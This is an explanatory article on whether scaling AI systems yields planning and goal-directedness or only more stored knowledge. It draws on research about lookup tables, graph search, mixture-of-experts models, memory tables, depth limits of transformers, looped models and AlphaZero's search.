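# What makes a growing AI system goal-directed rather than only better informed

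## Stored answers, search and goals

In AI research, goal-directedness is the degree to which a system uses its abilities to bring about a particular outcome, including when circumstances change. It is distinct from how much the system knows. As developers make AI systems larger, the systems nearly always store more, but only some also begin to plan or to act consistently toward an outcome. The reason for this difference is not obvious, partly because a system that has stored more answers can look the same from outside as one that has begun to plan.

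A program can give directions by looking up stored answers or by searching for a route. The first method uses a table with a row for every pair of places. The second stores only a map and works out a route when someone names a start and a destination. Adding one village to a map of a million places means storing one more point and a road or two. Adding it to the table takes two million new rows, one for each journey to or from the village.

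*Route Planning in Transportation Networks* (Bast, Delling and colleagues, 2015) compares stored answers with search on a road network of Western Europe with 18 million points. A full table of travel times would return an answer in 0.06 microseconds, the time of a single memory access, but it would fill about 1.2 million gibibytes, which is far too large to be practical. Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method that spreads outward from the start, always extending the quickest route found so far, needed 0.4 gibibytes and 2.2 seconds. Another method combines the two approaches, storing 18.8 gibibytes of partial results and answering in 0.56 microseconds. Stored answers are harder to keep current when travel times change. One closed road can alter entries all over the table, which takes about 145 hours of computing to fill, whereas Dijkstra's algorithm uses the new map at the next request.

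The table works by lookup. It produces an answer by retrieving something stored for the same input or a similar one, and its capacity is how much it can store. The route program works by search. It generates several possible courses of action, evaluates them and chooses among them. Planning is a broader term for choosing present actions based on their predicted consequences, whether through an explicit search program or inside a neural network. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) say that a planning system must form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and act under their influence. A policy is the rule that maps a situation to an action, or to probabilities of actions. Both the table and the route program are policies, so calling a system a policy doesn't specify its mechanism.

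Most of these systems are neural networks. A network's parameters are the adjustable numbers that training sets, and the number of parameters is the usual measure of its capacity. Its layers run in order, each working on the output of the one before, so the number of layers limits how much serial computation (steps that each need the previous step's result) fits into a single pass from input to output. Language models read and write text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Nearly all of these models are transformers, networks whose layers let each token position draw on information from other positions. A model may also write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before it answers, and each token in the chain allows another pass through the layers.

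A language model first learns to predict the next token, or piece of text, from the true text so far. Supervised fine-tuning then trains it to imitate example answers. In reinforcement learning (RL), the system acts and receives a score, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. To find out what a trained network is doing, researchers use probes and interventions. A probe is a small classifier trained to read a particular piece of information from the network's activations, the numbers it computes as it runs. An intervention changes those activations to test whether they cause the behaviour.

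### The path-star task

Road maps are too irregular for controlled experiments on planning. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, designed a much simpler problem. A path-star graph has a root node with several separate arms of equal length. The network receives the list of edges in random order, together with the root and the endpoint of one arm, and must give the path between them. The first node is the only real decision, because all the arms look alike from the root and each arm has only one way forward. Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026), in *The Depth Ceiling*, score only that node. The problem is more general than it might seem, because any graph built from junctions is a composition of such stars, as *Discrete Diffusion Models Exploit Asymmetry to Solve Lookahead Planning Tasks* (2026) points out.

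A graph with a root and two arms of two nodes each has five nodes, which can be labelled 1 to 5. Suppose the edges are 5→2, 3→1, 1→4 and 3→5, the root is 3 and the endpoint is 4. The only edge into 4 comes from 1, and the only edge into 1 comes from 3, so the path is 3, 1, 4.

A table with 120 rows could hold every case of this size. There are 5 choices for the root's label and 4! = 24 ways to place the other four labels. This counts each graph twice, because swapping the two arms gives the same graph, so there are 5 × 24 / 2 = 60 labelled graphs. Each graph has two possible endpoints, which makes 120 cases.

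With five arms of four nodes and 21 labels, the same reasoning gives 21!/5! graphs, or about 4 × 10^17, and with five endpoints each, about 2 × 10^18 rows. Bachmann and Nagarajan drew their labels from 100 possibilities, which raises the number of rows to roughly 4 × 10^39. They trained on 200,000 examples. These counts assume that the edge list is sorted before the lookup, since 20 edges can come in 20! different orders. Tracing back from the endpoint to the root takes 4 steps in each case.

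A system can also work forward, following each arm outward and keeping the one that ends in the right place, which here takes up to 20 steps. Strictly speaking, only the forward method is search, because tracing back never involves a choice. Both count as planning, since the first move depends on where it leads. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, use "planning" in much the same way, for reasoning that has to anticipate later steps before producing any output. The five-node graph is too small to test for planning. Xu and colleagues leave arms of two nodes out of their measurements, because the answer is then the node next to the endpoint, which simple pattern-matching finds.

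If the edges 1→4 and 5→2 become 1→2 and 5→4, the path to node 4 runs through 5 instead of 1. Tracing back from node 4 still gives the right path, 3, 5, 4. A complete table does too, because it has a row for the new graph. A partial table may not have that row, and if it falls back on the most similar one, it can return the old path, which now goes down the wrong arm. It may also lack the row needed when the destination changes from 4 to 2, whereas the tracing procedure only has to start from node 2. If someone adds a third arm, none of the 120 rows applies, but tracing back still takes two steps. However, if a node has two incoming edges, the procedure has no rule for choosing between them.

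A network trained on path-star graphs could end up resembling either the table or the procedure. Xu and colleagues found that small transformers memorised the training graphs when they failed to discover the multi-step solution. Networks with the same number of parameters did discover it on easier graphs, so capacity alone does not determine which of the two a network learns.

### A machine that answers everything from a table

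The behaviour of a large enough table of stored answers doesn't reveal that it is a table. The philosopher Ned Block illustrated this with an imaginary machine in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). The number of conversations that people could type in an hour is enormous but finite. Programmers record all those in which one party's remarks are sensible. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds the recorded conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. After the judge replies, the machine narrows the list to conversations that begin with all three sentences, and so on for the hour.

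Such a machine would pass a Turing test of that length, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell them apart. But Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because if it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun. He compares it to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by passing each one's moves to the other. The machine also shares the road table's weakness, because it would have no information about events after the recording unless the programmers updated it.

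McDermott (2013) disputes the verdict in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, replying that no programmers need to invent the answers. He argues that automatic program transformation could turn a working computational model of a mind into the table, and that there would then be no reason to deny the table whatever mental states the original had. Ben-Yami objects in *Behaviorism and psychologism* that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner process, shows its lack of intelligence.

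These are disputes about the word "intelligent". The narrower claim needed here is that two systems can give the same answers over a fixed range of inputs by different mechanisms. The table in McDermott's objection is an example, since it would match the program it came from for the whole hour.

Block stipulates that his machine's table covers every input, but no real network could store such a table. McDermott puts its size at 10^100 or more. Even the 4 × 10^39 rows of the path-star task far outnumber any network's parameters, so a network that reliably solved new graphs of that kind could not be retrieving a separate stored answer for each. Good performance on new problems is therefore evidence against a complete table, but the network could still be using a collection of rules of thumb that happens to work on the problems tried.

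### Three tests

The causal test checks whether an internal representation of a future outcome causes the present action. Bush and colleagues applied it to a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and one bad push can make the level unsolvable. They trained probes to read from the network's activations whether a box would later leave a given square, and in which direction. Because a probe may work out the future from the board itself, they also trained probes on the visible board alone for comparison. Even a clear reading shows only that the activations contain the information, which might play no part in the choice of move. The decisive step is to write a different plan into the activations and see whether the network carries it out. A table of stored answers fails this step, because changing the last entry in a row that lists the whole path 3,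 1, 4 leaves the first move as it was.

The thinking-time test checks whether a system does better when it can compute for longer before acting. Guez, Mirza and colleagues introduced it in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019), where they defined planning by its effects on behaviour rather than by its mechanism. They let a Sokoban network run extra steps before its first move in a level. A table of stored answers gains nothing from the extra steps because its entries stay the same, but a search that stops early may not yet have found the route. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), six extra steps prevented a mistake in one case, and across levels the network's plans grew longer during such steps.

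Improvement with extra time is weaker evidence of planning than the causal test gives. Extra time also helps with long multiplication, which doesn't require predicting consequences, and it won't help a planner that already finishes within its normal time. Bush and colleagues noted that planning-like behaviour could have other causes, so they looked inside their network.

The changed-situation test checks whether behaviour still reaches the goal when circumstances differ from those in training. Psychologists have long used a version of it with rats that have learned to press a lever for food. The experimenter makes the food unattractive, for instance by giving the rats an injection that makes them ill after they eat it, then returns them to the lever without delivering any more food. A rat that pressed to get the food should now press less, while one that pressed out of habit should carry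 on. Habit in this sense is close to lookup, because the rat acts on a stored value for pressing, regardless of what pressing now brings. This experiment changes the value of the outcome. With AI systems, one can also keep the outcome the same and obstruct the way to it, by closing a road or moving a box. Either way, the change must be one that training did not cover, because a lookup table with a row for the closed road would also pass.

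A system can pass the causal test and the thinking-time test without having a stable goal. The route program passes both, because its calculation of where each road leads determines which turn it recommends, and it needs its two seconds to find the best route. But it has no destination of its own. If one person asks for a route to Lyon and the next asks for Ghent, Lyon has no effect on the second route. If a driver gives up halfway, the program does nothing about it. Planning connects an outcome to an action, but it doesn't determine which outcome that is, whether the same outcome will guide the next action, or whether the system will make full use of its planning.

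*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues, 2025) defines goal-directedness as a model's "propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal", which separates it from ability. A model that is poor at measuring blocks can still be fully goal-directed when it builds a tower, provided it does as well as its measuring allows. A model that measures carefully when that is its whole task, but carelessly when measuring is part of a larger task, is failing to use an ability it has. The definition concerns a goal that somebody has given the model. A goal that persists from one task to the next without being restated is a stronger property, and passing the changed-situation test within a single task does not establish it.

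A system can also be goal-directed with almost no planning. A thermostat predicts nothing, but within the limits of its heater it keeps a room at 20 degrees when someone opens a window or the weather turns cold.

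## What more storage buys

An ordinary, or dense, language model uses every parameter to process every token. Doubling the parameters therefore roughly doubles the computation, and if the larger model does better, either change could be the reason. Three designs add storage with little extra computation per token, which makes it easier to see the effect of storage alone.

The most common is the mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of a transformer contains a feed-forward block, a small network that processes one token position at a time. A mixture-of-experts model has many of these blocks, called experts, in each layer. A router scores the experts for each token, sends the token to the few with the highest scores and adds up their outputs. The parameters a token uses are called its active parameters. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) lists Kimi K3 with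 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 104 billion, or 3.7%, are active for each token.

Another design gives the network a learned memory table, a large array of vectors from which it fetches a few for each token. Adding vectors lets the table hold more without increasing the number fetched. External retrieval keeps the material outside the network, and a search program finds relevant documents and adds them to the prompt. People can then correct a document without retraining the network, but the network has more text to read, and *Memory Grafting* (Cheng, Guan and colleagues, 2026) points out that this slows it down in use. Retrieval is plainly lookup, but it is less clear what a network does with extra storage of its own.

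### Experts help memory more than reasoning

In *Mixture of Parrots*, Jelassi, Mohri and colleagues (2024) compared mixture-of-experts models with dense models that have the same total number of parameters. They found, through experiments and proofs about small networks, that whether the mixture-of-experts model is as good depends on the task.

The memory task in their proofs is to store arbitrary yes-or-no labels for n random inputs. There are 2^n ways to assign the labels, and a network with W parameters of c bits each has at most 2^(cW) possible settings, so it can store at most c labels per parameter. Trained networks may store far fewer. A dense network therefore needs on the order of n parameters, all of them active. A mixture-of-experts network needs about as many in total, but its router can divide the inputs among K experts, so that each expert stores about n/K labels. The router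 takes about K × m parameters, where m is the width, the number of values that a layer holds for each token. With a million labels, a width of 100 and 100 experts, the router and one expert each need about 10,000 parameters, so about 20,000 are active, compared with roughly a million in the dense network (ignoring constants and logarithmic factors).

The reasoning task is to decide whether a path of exactly two edges connects two given nodes of a graph. In a one-layer transformer, the attention mechanism has to pack what it has gathered about the edges into a vector before an expert receives it. If the vector is too narrow, it loses information that no number of experts can recover. A dense network whose width equals the number of nodes can solve the problem. A network with the same total size but 64 experts has to be about eight times narrower, because its width shrinks with the square root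 of the number of experts. Jelassi and colleagues proved that beyond a certain number of experts, such a network is too narrow for the task. Because the proof covers a single layer and real models have dozens, the researchers also trained larger networks.

One experiment used invented phone books of 100,000 to 3 million entries and measured the largest book for which a model gave at least 90% of the requested numbers correctly. That size depended on the model's total parameters, regardless of how many were active. One mixture-of-experts model with 42 million active parameters stored more than a dense model with ten times as many parameters. In the other experiment, models trained on a million graphs had to find shortest paths in new graphs of 50 nodes. Adding experts helped little on this task, while dense models kept improving as they were made wider.

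The same gap appeared when Jelassi and colleagues trained models on about 65 billion tokens of ordinary text or mathematics. Mixture-of-experts models matched dense models of the same total size on questions about facts but did worse on commonsense and mathematics problems. The dense models did far more computation per token, and the extra storage in the mixture-of-experts models did not make up for the difference, so the result doesn't mean that adding experts harms reasoning. The models in each comparison had the same number of layers, so the dense models' advantage came from wider layers and not from more serial steps.

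In *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks*, Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues (2025) found that adding experts can make a model worse at some tasks. They trained models with 8 to 256 experts per layer on the same 125 billion tokens. As the number of experts grew, the models steadily improved at predicting the next token of the training text and at answering trivia questions from TriviaQA. But scores on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, could rise and then fall. Programming scores showed a similar reversal in models with many active parameters.

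Nakamura and colleagues explain that each expert learns only from the tokens the router sends it, so with more experts and the same training text, each one sees fewer examples. This matters less for storing facts than for learning a method that works on new problems. Mathematics scores peaked at about 20 training tokens per parameter, or roughly 6 billion parameters for this amount of text. Reinforcement learning on GSM8K problems and taking the most common of 128 answers both raised the scores, but neither removed the decline past the peak. They also note that more training text might raise the best number of experts, so their result doesn't imply that a model like Kimi K3 has too many.

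Evidence from finished models is weaker, because the models differ in more than their number of experts, but it also suggests that more storage helps with factual knowledge. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) tested 41 open mixture-of-experts models on factual questions. Total parameters accounted for 67% of the variation in their scores, and active parameters for 41%. In *MobileMoE* (2026), a comparison of small models from several developers, mixture-of-experts models had their largest advantage on knowledge and reading tests.

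The line between memory and reasoning tests is not sharp. In HellaSwag, a model picks the most sensible continuation of a short description. Jelassi and colleagues classify it as a reasoning test, while Nakamura and colleagues classify it as a memory test. The contrast between trivia and mathematics doesn't depend on which classification is right.

### A lookup table inside a language model

A standard transformer has no separate operation for looking something up, so it uses its layers to recall fixed phrases. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026) reproduces an example in which researchers translated a model's activations at the last word of "Diana, Princess of Wales" into text. The activations stood for a country in the first three layers, a royal title in the next two, and Diana only in the sixth. Cheng and Tian's team, mostly from the Chinese AI company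 DeepSeek, built a memory table called Engram to take over this recall.

Engram first merges tokens that differ only in details such as capital letters, which shrinks a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens by 23%. At each position in the text, it then looks up two sequences, the last two tokens and the last three. About 10^15 three-token sequences are possible, far too many for a table with one row each, so Engram uses a hash function, a fixed calculation that turns any sequence into a row number. Unrelated sequences sometimes get the same row. To limit the errors this causes, the largest models use eight hash functions for each sequence length, each with its own table, and join the 16 vectors they fetch into one.

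The fetched vector depends only on the last few tokens. "Milky Way" brings up the same vector whether the text is about astronomy or chocolate bars. Engram uses a gate to decide how much of the vector to let through:

α = σ(h · k / √d)

Here h is the model's activation vector at that position, which carries information from earlier in the text, and k is a vector that the model computes from the fetched one. Both are rescaled to a standard size, and d is the number of entries in each. The function σ keeps α between 0 and 1. α is close to 1 when the fetched vector suits the context and close to 0 when it doesn't, in which case little of the vector gets through. After a small step that mixes in information from neighbouring positions, the model adds the result to its activations and continues as usual.

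Cheng, Tian and colleagues tested how much of a model the table should take up. They kept the total number of parameters and the number active per token fixed, and varied how they split the inactive parameters between experts and the table. The prediction error followed a U-shaped curve and was lowest when the table had about 20–25% of the inactive parameters. In the larger of two sets of models, the error fell from 1.7248 with experts alone to 1.7109. A model with 60% of its inactive parameters in the table still did about as well as one with experts alone.

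The error rose again when the table replaced nearly all the inactive experts. The researchers conclude that "memory cannot replace computation in this regime". They infer this from prediction error on ordinary text, and the experiment did not test reasoning separately. In another experiment, they enlarged the table from about 260,000 to 10 million slots and left the rest of the model unchanged. The error kept falling, so a larger table still helps when it doesn't take parameters away from the experts.

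They then trained two models with 26.7 billion parameters each, 3.8 billion of them active, on the same 262 billion tokens. One had 72 experts per layer to choose from. The other had 55, with a table of 5.7 billion parameters in place of the other 17.

| Test | What it covers | Experts only | With Engram |
|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA | facts | 19.2 | 19.4 |
| TriviaQA | facts | 48.8 | 50.7 |
| MMLU | exam questions in many subjects | 57.4 | 60.4 |
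| MATH | competition mathematics | 28.3 | 30.7 |
| BBH | varied reasoning problems | 50.9 | 55.9 |

The paper's abstract gives the MMLU gain as 3.4 points, but its detailed results give 3.0. The 5.0-point gain on BBH was larger than the gain on either test of facts, which is surprising for a lookup table.

Cheng, Tian and colleagues attribute this to the table freeing up layers. If the table supplies a phrase's meaning in the second layer, later layers don't have to assemble it. The model has the same number of layers, but more of them can work on the problem itself. Deeper and looped networks add serial steps more directly.

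Several measurements fit this explanation. When the researchers converted each layer's activations into a prediction of the next token, the early layers' predictions were closer to the final one in the Engram model than in the model without a table. Activations in the Engram model's fifth layer most resembled those in about the twelfth layer of the other model. In a smaller model with a single table, the table helped most in the second layer and less as the researchers moved it deeper. These comparisons do not prove that the freed layers caused the better reasoning scores, because layers with similar activations may perform different functions.

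Switching off the table in a trained model cut scores on factual tests to 29–44% of their previous level, but reading comprehension scores only to 81–93%. This suggests that the table held much of the model's factual knowledge, though part of the drop may have occurred because the model was never trained to run without the table.

The reasoning gains may not carry over to other models. A separate team, Cheng, Guan and colleagues, compared plain Engram with experts alone at two smaller model sizes. Engram's average score over nine tests was higher at 2.8 billion parameters (52.43 against 51.95) but lower at 0.92 billion (45.03 against 45.62).

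### When stored facts form a map

A table like Engram's has no built-in record of how its entries relate to one another, so a network that stores the edges of a graph this way still has to combine them to find a path. However, Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2026) found in *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* that networks can store edges in a form that makes distant connections easy to read off.

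Their two models of memory both start with an embedding for each node u, a vector written Φ(u). Both also give a score f(u)[v] for naming v as a neighbour of u. In associative memory the score is

f(u)[v] = Φ(u)ᵀ W Φ(v)

The embeddings are arbitrary and nearly at right angles to one another, so they reveal nothing about the graph. The matrix W holds the edges, with one term for each, and the score is high only if an edge joins u and v. In geometric memory the simplest form of the score is

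f(u)[v] = Φ(u) · Φ(v)

The network encodes the graph in the arrangement of its embeddings, without a separate record of edges. Nodes near each other in the graph have similar vectors, even if they never appeared together in training.

Suppose a path-star graph has a root R and two arms, R→A→B→C and R→X→Y→Z, and the task is to find the first step from R towards C. With associative memory, the network has to recall that B comes before C and then that A comes before B. The direct score between C and A is about zero because no edge joins them. With geometric memory, the nodes could be unit vectors spaced 20 degrees apart on an arc, in the order C, B, A, R, X, Y, Z. The score for a pair is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 0.77 for C and A but 0.17 for C and X, so the network can choose A in one comparison. If each arm had 30 nodes instead of three, associative memory would need 29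 lookups instead of two, but geometric memory would still need only one comparison if the vectors were suitably arranged.

Noroozizadeh and colleagues tested this on fixed path-star graphs that never appeared in the prompt. The graphs had 5,000 or 10,000 arms, path lengths from 5 to 10, and up to 50,000 nodes. During training, the networks had to memorise every edge in both directions and practise finding paths to 75% of the endpoints. The researchers then gave them one of the remaining endpoints and asked for the path from the root. The networks had seen each edge of that path, but never the whole path.

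The networks' accuracy on the unseen paths varied between graphs and reached up to 100%. A random choice of arm would be right at most once in 5,000 attempts. The networks also succeeded when they were scored during training only on the first node, the one that requires looking ahead. This held for transformers and for Mamba, a different type of network.

As expected, an endpoint's embedding was closer to that of the first node of its own arm than to those of the first nodes of other arms. When the researchers froze a transformer's embeddings at arbitrary values, it failed to learn the task even after 50,000 passes through the training data. This is evidence that the arrangement matters, although freezing the embeddings may also have made learning harder in other ways. The embeddings make it possible to solve the task with a single comparison, but the networks may have taken more steps, since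 they had 12 layers and most had placeholder tokens that gave them room for extra computation.

The arrangement also formed in networks trained only on single edges, so practice on other paths was not necessary for it. These networks still needed further training to produce paths, and their accuracy reached a high peak, then quickly fell.

It is unclear why the networks did not end up with associative memory, since they had enough room for it. Noroozizadeh and colleagues cite a theoretical result that a layer with about m² adjustable parameters, where m is the length of the embeddings, can store about m² associations. Most of their transformers had m = 384, so such a layer could store about 147,000 associations. A path-star graph with 50,000 nodes has only about 50,000 edges, each of which takes about 16 bits to list. On very small graphs, training reached an associative solution in two steps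 when the embeddings were frozen, while the geometric solution took a hundred or more.

In effect, training does part of the pathfinding in advance and stores the result in the embeddings. The network can then choose the same first move a planner would, without tracing the route. Unlike storing a separate answer for each endpoint, this works for endpoints whose paths the network has never seen. It still depends on the graph staying the same. If someone moved C from the end of one arm to the end of the other, the network's stored vector for C would still point towards A, presumably until further training changed it. When each problem's prompt contains a new graph, networks with the usual next-token training fail even on small path-star graphs.

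These experiments scored text predictions, answers to test questions and paths to endpoints the researchers had chosen. None measured goal pursuit. The researchers didn't block a path to see whether a network would find another way to the same endpoint, or check whether it would keep working towards that endpoint after its first answer.

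## More computation per decision

Extra experts and memory tables let a network store more, but they don't add layers, so the number of serial steps stays the same. Search depends on these steps. A program exploring a map can't look past a junction it hasn't reached, and a chess program can't choose a reply until it knows which move it is replying to. Developers can provide more serial steps by adding layers, running the same layers again, letting a model write out intermediate results, or placing the network inside a search program.

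### What a fixed number of layers can compute

Following a path of 16 edges one edge at a time takes 16 steps, but a network that works on all the nodes at once needs only four. It starts with a record, for every node, of which nodes are one edge away. The first step joins these records to find which nodes are up to two edges away, and the next three steps extend the range to 4, 8 and 16. The number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the path's length, but a transformer's number of layers is fixed.

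Complexity theorists describe the resulting limit with a class of problems called TC⁰. These are the problems that constant-depth circuits of AND, OR, NOT and majority-vote gates can solve when the number of gates grows at most polynomially with the size of the input. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys results showing that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in TC⁰, assuming it computes with about log n bits of precision on an input of n tokens. Deciding whether a directed graph has a path from one node to another is probably outside TC⁰, but this rests on a conjecture. In August 2026 the survey still listed as open whether TC⁰ contains every problem that a computer can solve in polynomial time.

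The limit applies to inputs of unbounded length, so a given network may still handle every graph it is likely to be given. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, worked out how large those graphs can be. Their construction uses the doubling method and needs 18 + 2⌈log₂ n⌉ layers for a graph of n nodes, so 32 layers are enough for 128 nodes and 80 layers for about 2.1 billion. However, it also needs n³ blank tokens as working space, which is about 2 million tokens for the smaller graph and 10^28 for the larger one.

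Making the layers wider is a poor substitute for adding more of them. Merrill and Sabharwal trained transformers to track five objects through a long series of rearrangements. Tracking a series twice as long required about five more layers. Doubling the width of a six-layer network let it track only about seven more rearrangements.

Chain of thought relaxes the limit because each generated token adds a pass through the layers. If the number of tokens grows only with the logarithm of the input length, the model stays within TC⁰. If it can grow polynomially, transformers can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer solves in polynomial time, including graph search. The proof assumes logarithmic precision and an idealised form of attention that divides its weight equally among the highest-scoring positions. It shows only that suitable parameters exist, and training may not find them.

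Extra layers still help a model that writes out its steps. Ma and Sojoudi (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, proved that two layers are enough for a written-out depth-first search, which follows one branch to a dead end and then backs up to try another. A network with k ≥ 3 layers can also look 1 + 2^(k−3) steps ahead before choosing a branch, which is two steps with three layers and 129 with ten.

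### Learning to search a graph

Saparov and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, tested whether transformers learn such a method through training. They gave small transformers a list of one-way edges, a start node and a goal node, and asked for the next node on a path from start to goal. A node could have several incoming edges, so even tracing back from the goal could involve choices.

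Randomly generated graphs were poor training data because the network rarely had to look more than one or two steps ahead. The researchers therefore built a balanced set of graphs, in which the required look-ahead varied evenly and simple shortcuts failed. A six-layer network trained on 883 million of these examples, with up to 41 nodes each, was almost always right on new graphs. A network trained on the random graphs did badly when it had to look further ahead. Another, trained on look-aheads of up to 12 steps, could also handle 13 and 14 steps, but no more.

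Saparov and colleagues altered individual attention weights in the successful networks and traced which ones affected the answer. They found that the networks used a version of the doubling method. For each node, the network stored a set of nodes reachable from it, and each layer merged some of these sets into larger ones. They found this method in almost all the examples they examined, but not in an untrained network. The merges were often smaller than they could have been, probably because the network had more layers than it needed. That would explain why the network trained on 12 steps did not extend its method much further.

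When the researchers then made the graphs larger but kept the network at eight layers, the share of training runs that succeeded fell almost to zero. Eight doublings can cover 256 steps, so a shortage of layers is an unlikely cause. They also trained networks of widely varying sizes on 31-node graphs. The larger networks reached a mediocre solution sooner but showed no clear advantage in finding the full one. When the networks wrote out a depth-first search, they needed fewer layers but still struggled as graphs grew. Larger networks learned this version of the task from fewer examples, but not with less computation.

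Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025) partly answer this in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, tracing much of the problem to the training data. They proved that a simplified transformer with L layers can determine which nodes are connected as long as no two connected nodes are more than 3^L steps apart. Each layer triples the range because it can join three known stretches of path. When many training graphs exceed this range, the correct method can't fit them, and training favours the shortcut of guessing from how many neighbours each node has.

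They checked this with ordinary two-layer transformers, whose range is nine steps. Trained on random graphs of 20 nodes, a network was nearly perfect on new graphs of the same kind. It almost always failed on two separate chains of ten nodes, although no path in them is longer than nine steps. After the researchers removed the training graphs that exceeded the range, the network handled the chains too. But networks trained only on short paths didn't learn to handle longer ones.

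The order of training may also matter. *Agentic Transformers Provably Learn to Search via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that a simplified transformer, trained by reinforcement learning on trees one level deep and then two, can learn a depth-first search that works on deeper trees. These replies make it likely that transformers can learn search. They don't overturn the finding about size, because neither compares small and large networks on the balanced graphs of Saparov and colleagues.

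### Running the same layers again

A looped transformer passes its activations through the same block of layers several times before it answers, which adds serial steps without adding parameters. In *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts*, Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues (2025) compared looped models with models that had the same number of parameters and with models that did the same amount of computation.

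On some tasks, running the same layer repeatedly worked almost as well as adding more layers. A one-layer transformer never added 32 three-digit numbers correctly. The same layer run 12 times was right in 99.6% of cases, and an ordinary 12-layer model was right in 100%. The researchers then trained language models on 250 billion tokens of text. In the table below, the first two models have the same number of parameters, and the last two do the same amount of computation per token.

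| Test | 12 layers, run once | 12 layers, run twice | 24 layers, run once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions, no text supplied | 8.2 | 9.3 | 11.2 |
| Questions about a supplied text | 26.9 | 30.8 | 33.9 |
| Mathematical word problems | 26.7 | 34.3 | 29.3 |
| Simple reasoning exercises | 35.7 | 51.2 | 47.5 |

In one of the simple exercises, the model reads a chain such as a = 1, b = 2, c = a, d = b and must give the value of d. On the simple exercises and the word problems, the looped model outperformed a model with twice as many distinct layers. On factual questions, it made up only about a third of the difference. A model that ran four layers six times showed a sharper contrast, scoring 56.9 on the simple exercises but 6.7 on factual questions.

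Even so, looping improved factual answers, since the same four layers run once scored only 1.8. The loops may help a model interpret the question or use what it has stored. They probably don't let it store more. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) found that a model could memorise about 2 bits of invented facts per parameter whether it ran its layers once or four times. In the same work, looped models did better than unlooped models of equal size on a task that required manipulating stored knowledge.

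Reasoning tests show looping at its best. On ordinary text, at matched computation, it has a cost. Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, trained 116 models and fitted a formula for the size of the unlooped model that would predict text equally well:

N_eff = N_once + r^0.46 × N_rec

N_once counts the parameters that run once, N_rec counts those in the loop, and r is the number of times the loop runs. The exponent on r would be 1 if running a block again were as good as adding a new block, and 0 if it did nothing. With an exponent of 0.46, parameters repeated four times count for about 1.9 times their number (4^0.46) but use four times the computation. A looped model with 410 million parameters therefore did about as well as an unlooped one with 580 million, but took as much computation to train as one with a billion.

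A more recent design may narrow this gap. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Loop the Loopies!*, report that their looped mixture-of-experts model, with 20 billion parameters, substantially outperforms an unlooped one with 30 billion. The two took about the same time to train, but the looped model did about 1.42 times as much nominal computation in that time. Storing fewer layers left memory for larger batches, which made the hardware more efficient. Comparing models at equal training time is useful to a developer paying for the hardware, but it is different from comparing them at equal computation.

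Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning to Compute Is Not Learning to Retain or Reuse* that running a looped network for more loops than it used in training can also turn a correct answer into a wrong one. Loops and storage seem to complement each other. In *Adaptive Loops and Memory in Transformers* (2026), loops mainly improved mathematical reasoning, while added memory banks helped recover performance on commonsense questions.

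### The parts of an explicit search

In a looped network, it is hard to tell which part predicts consequences and which part judges them. An explicit search program has separate parts for modeling what each action leads to, scoring the results, and deciding what to examine next.

AlphaZero, a program from the company DeepMind, plays chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi this way. Silver, Hubert and colleagues described it in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go through self-play* (2018). The model of consequences is simply the rules of the game. A neural network serves as the evaluator, scoring a position from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. The same network also suggests a probability for each move. The method is called Monte Carlo tree search, and it builds up a tree of possible continuations by repeatedly choosing the move a with the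 highest value of

Q(s,a) + C × P(s,a) × √N(s) / (1 + N(s,a))

Q(s,a) is the average evaluation of the positions the search has examined after playing move a in position s. P(s,a) is the probability the network assigns to that move. N(s) is the number of times the search has passed through s, and N(s,a) is the number of times it has tried a from there. The second term is a bonus for promising moves that the search has rarely tried, and C sets its size.

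Suppose the search has passed through a position 100 times and C is 1.25, close to the value AlphaZero uses early in a search. The position has three legal moves.

| Move | Q | P | Times tried | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.5 | 70 | 0.088 | 0.388 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.3 | 25 | 0.144 | 0.394 |
| C | −0.10 | 0.2 | 5 | 0.417 | 0.317 |

The search picks B, although A has the better average. It applies the same formula to the positions that follow, taking each player's point of view in turn, until it reaches a position it hasn't examined before, which the network evaluates. If the score is −0.53 for the player choosing among A, B and C, B's average falls from 0.25 to 0.22, and the next pass picks A. When AlphaZero's search time runs out in a match, it plays the move it has tried most often.

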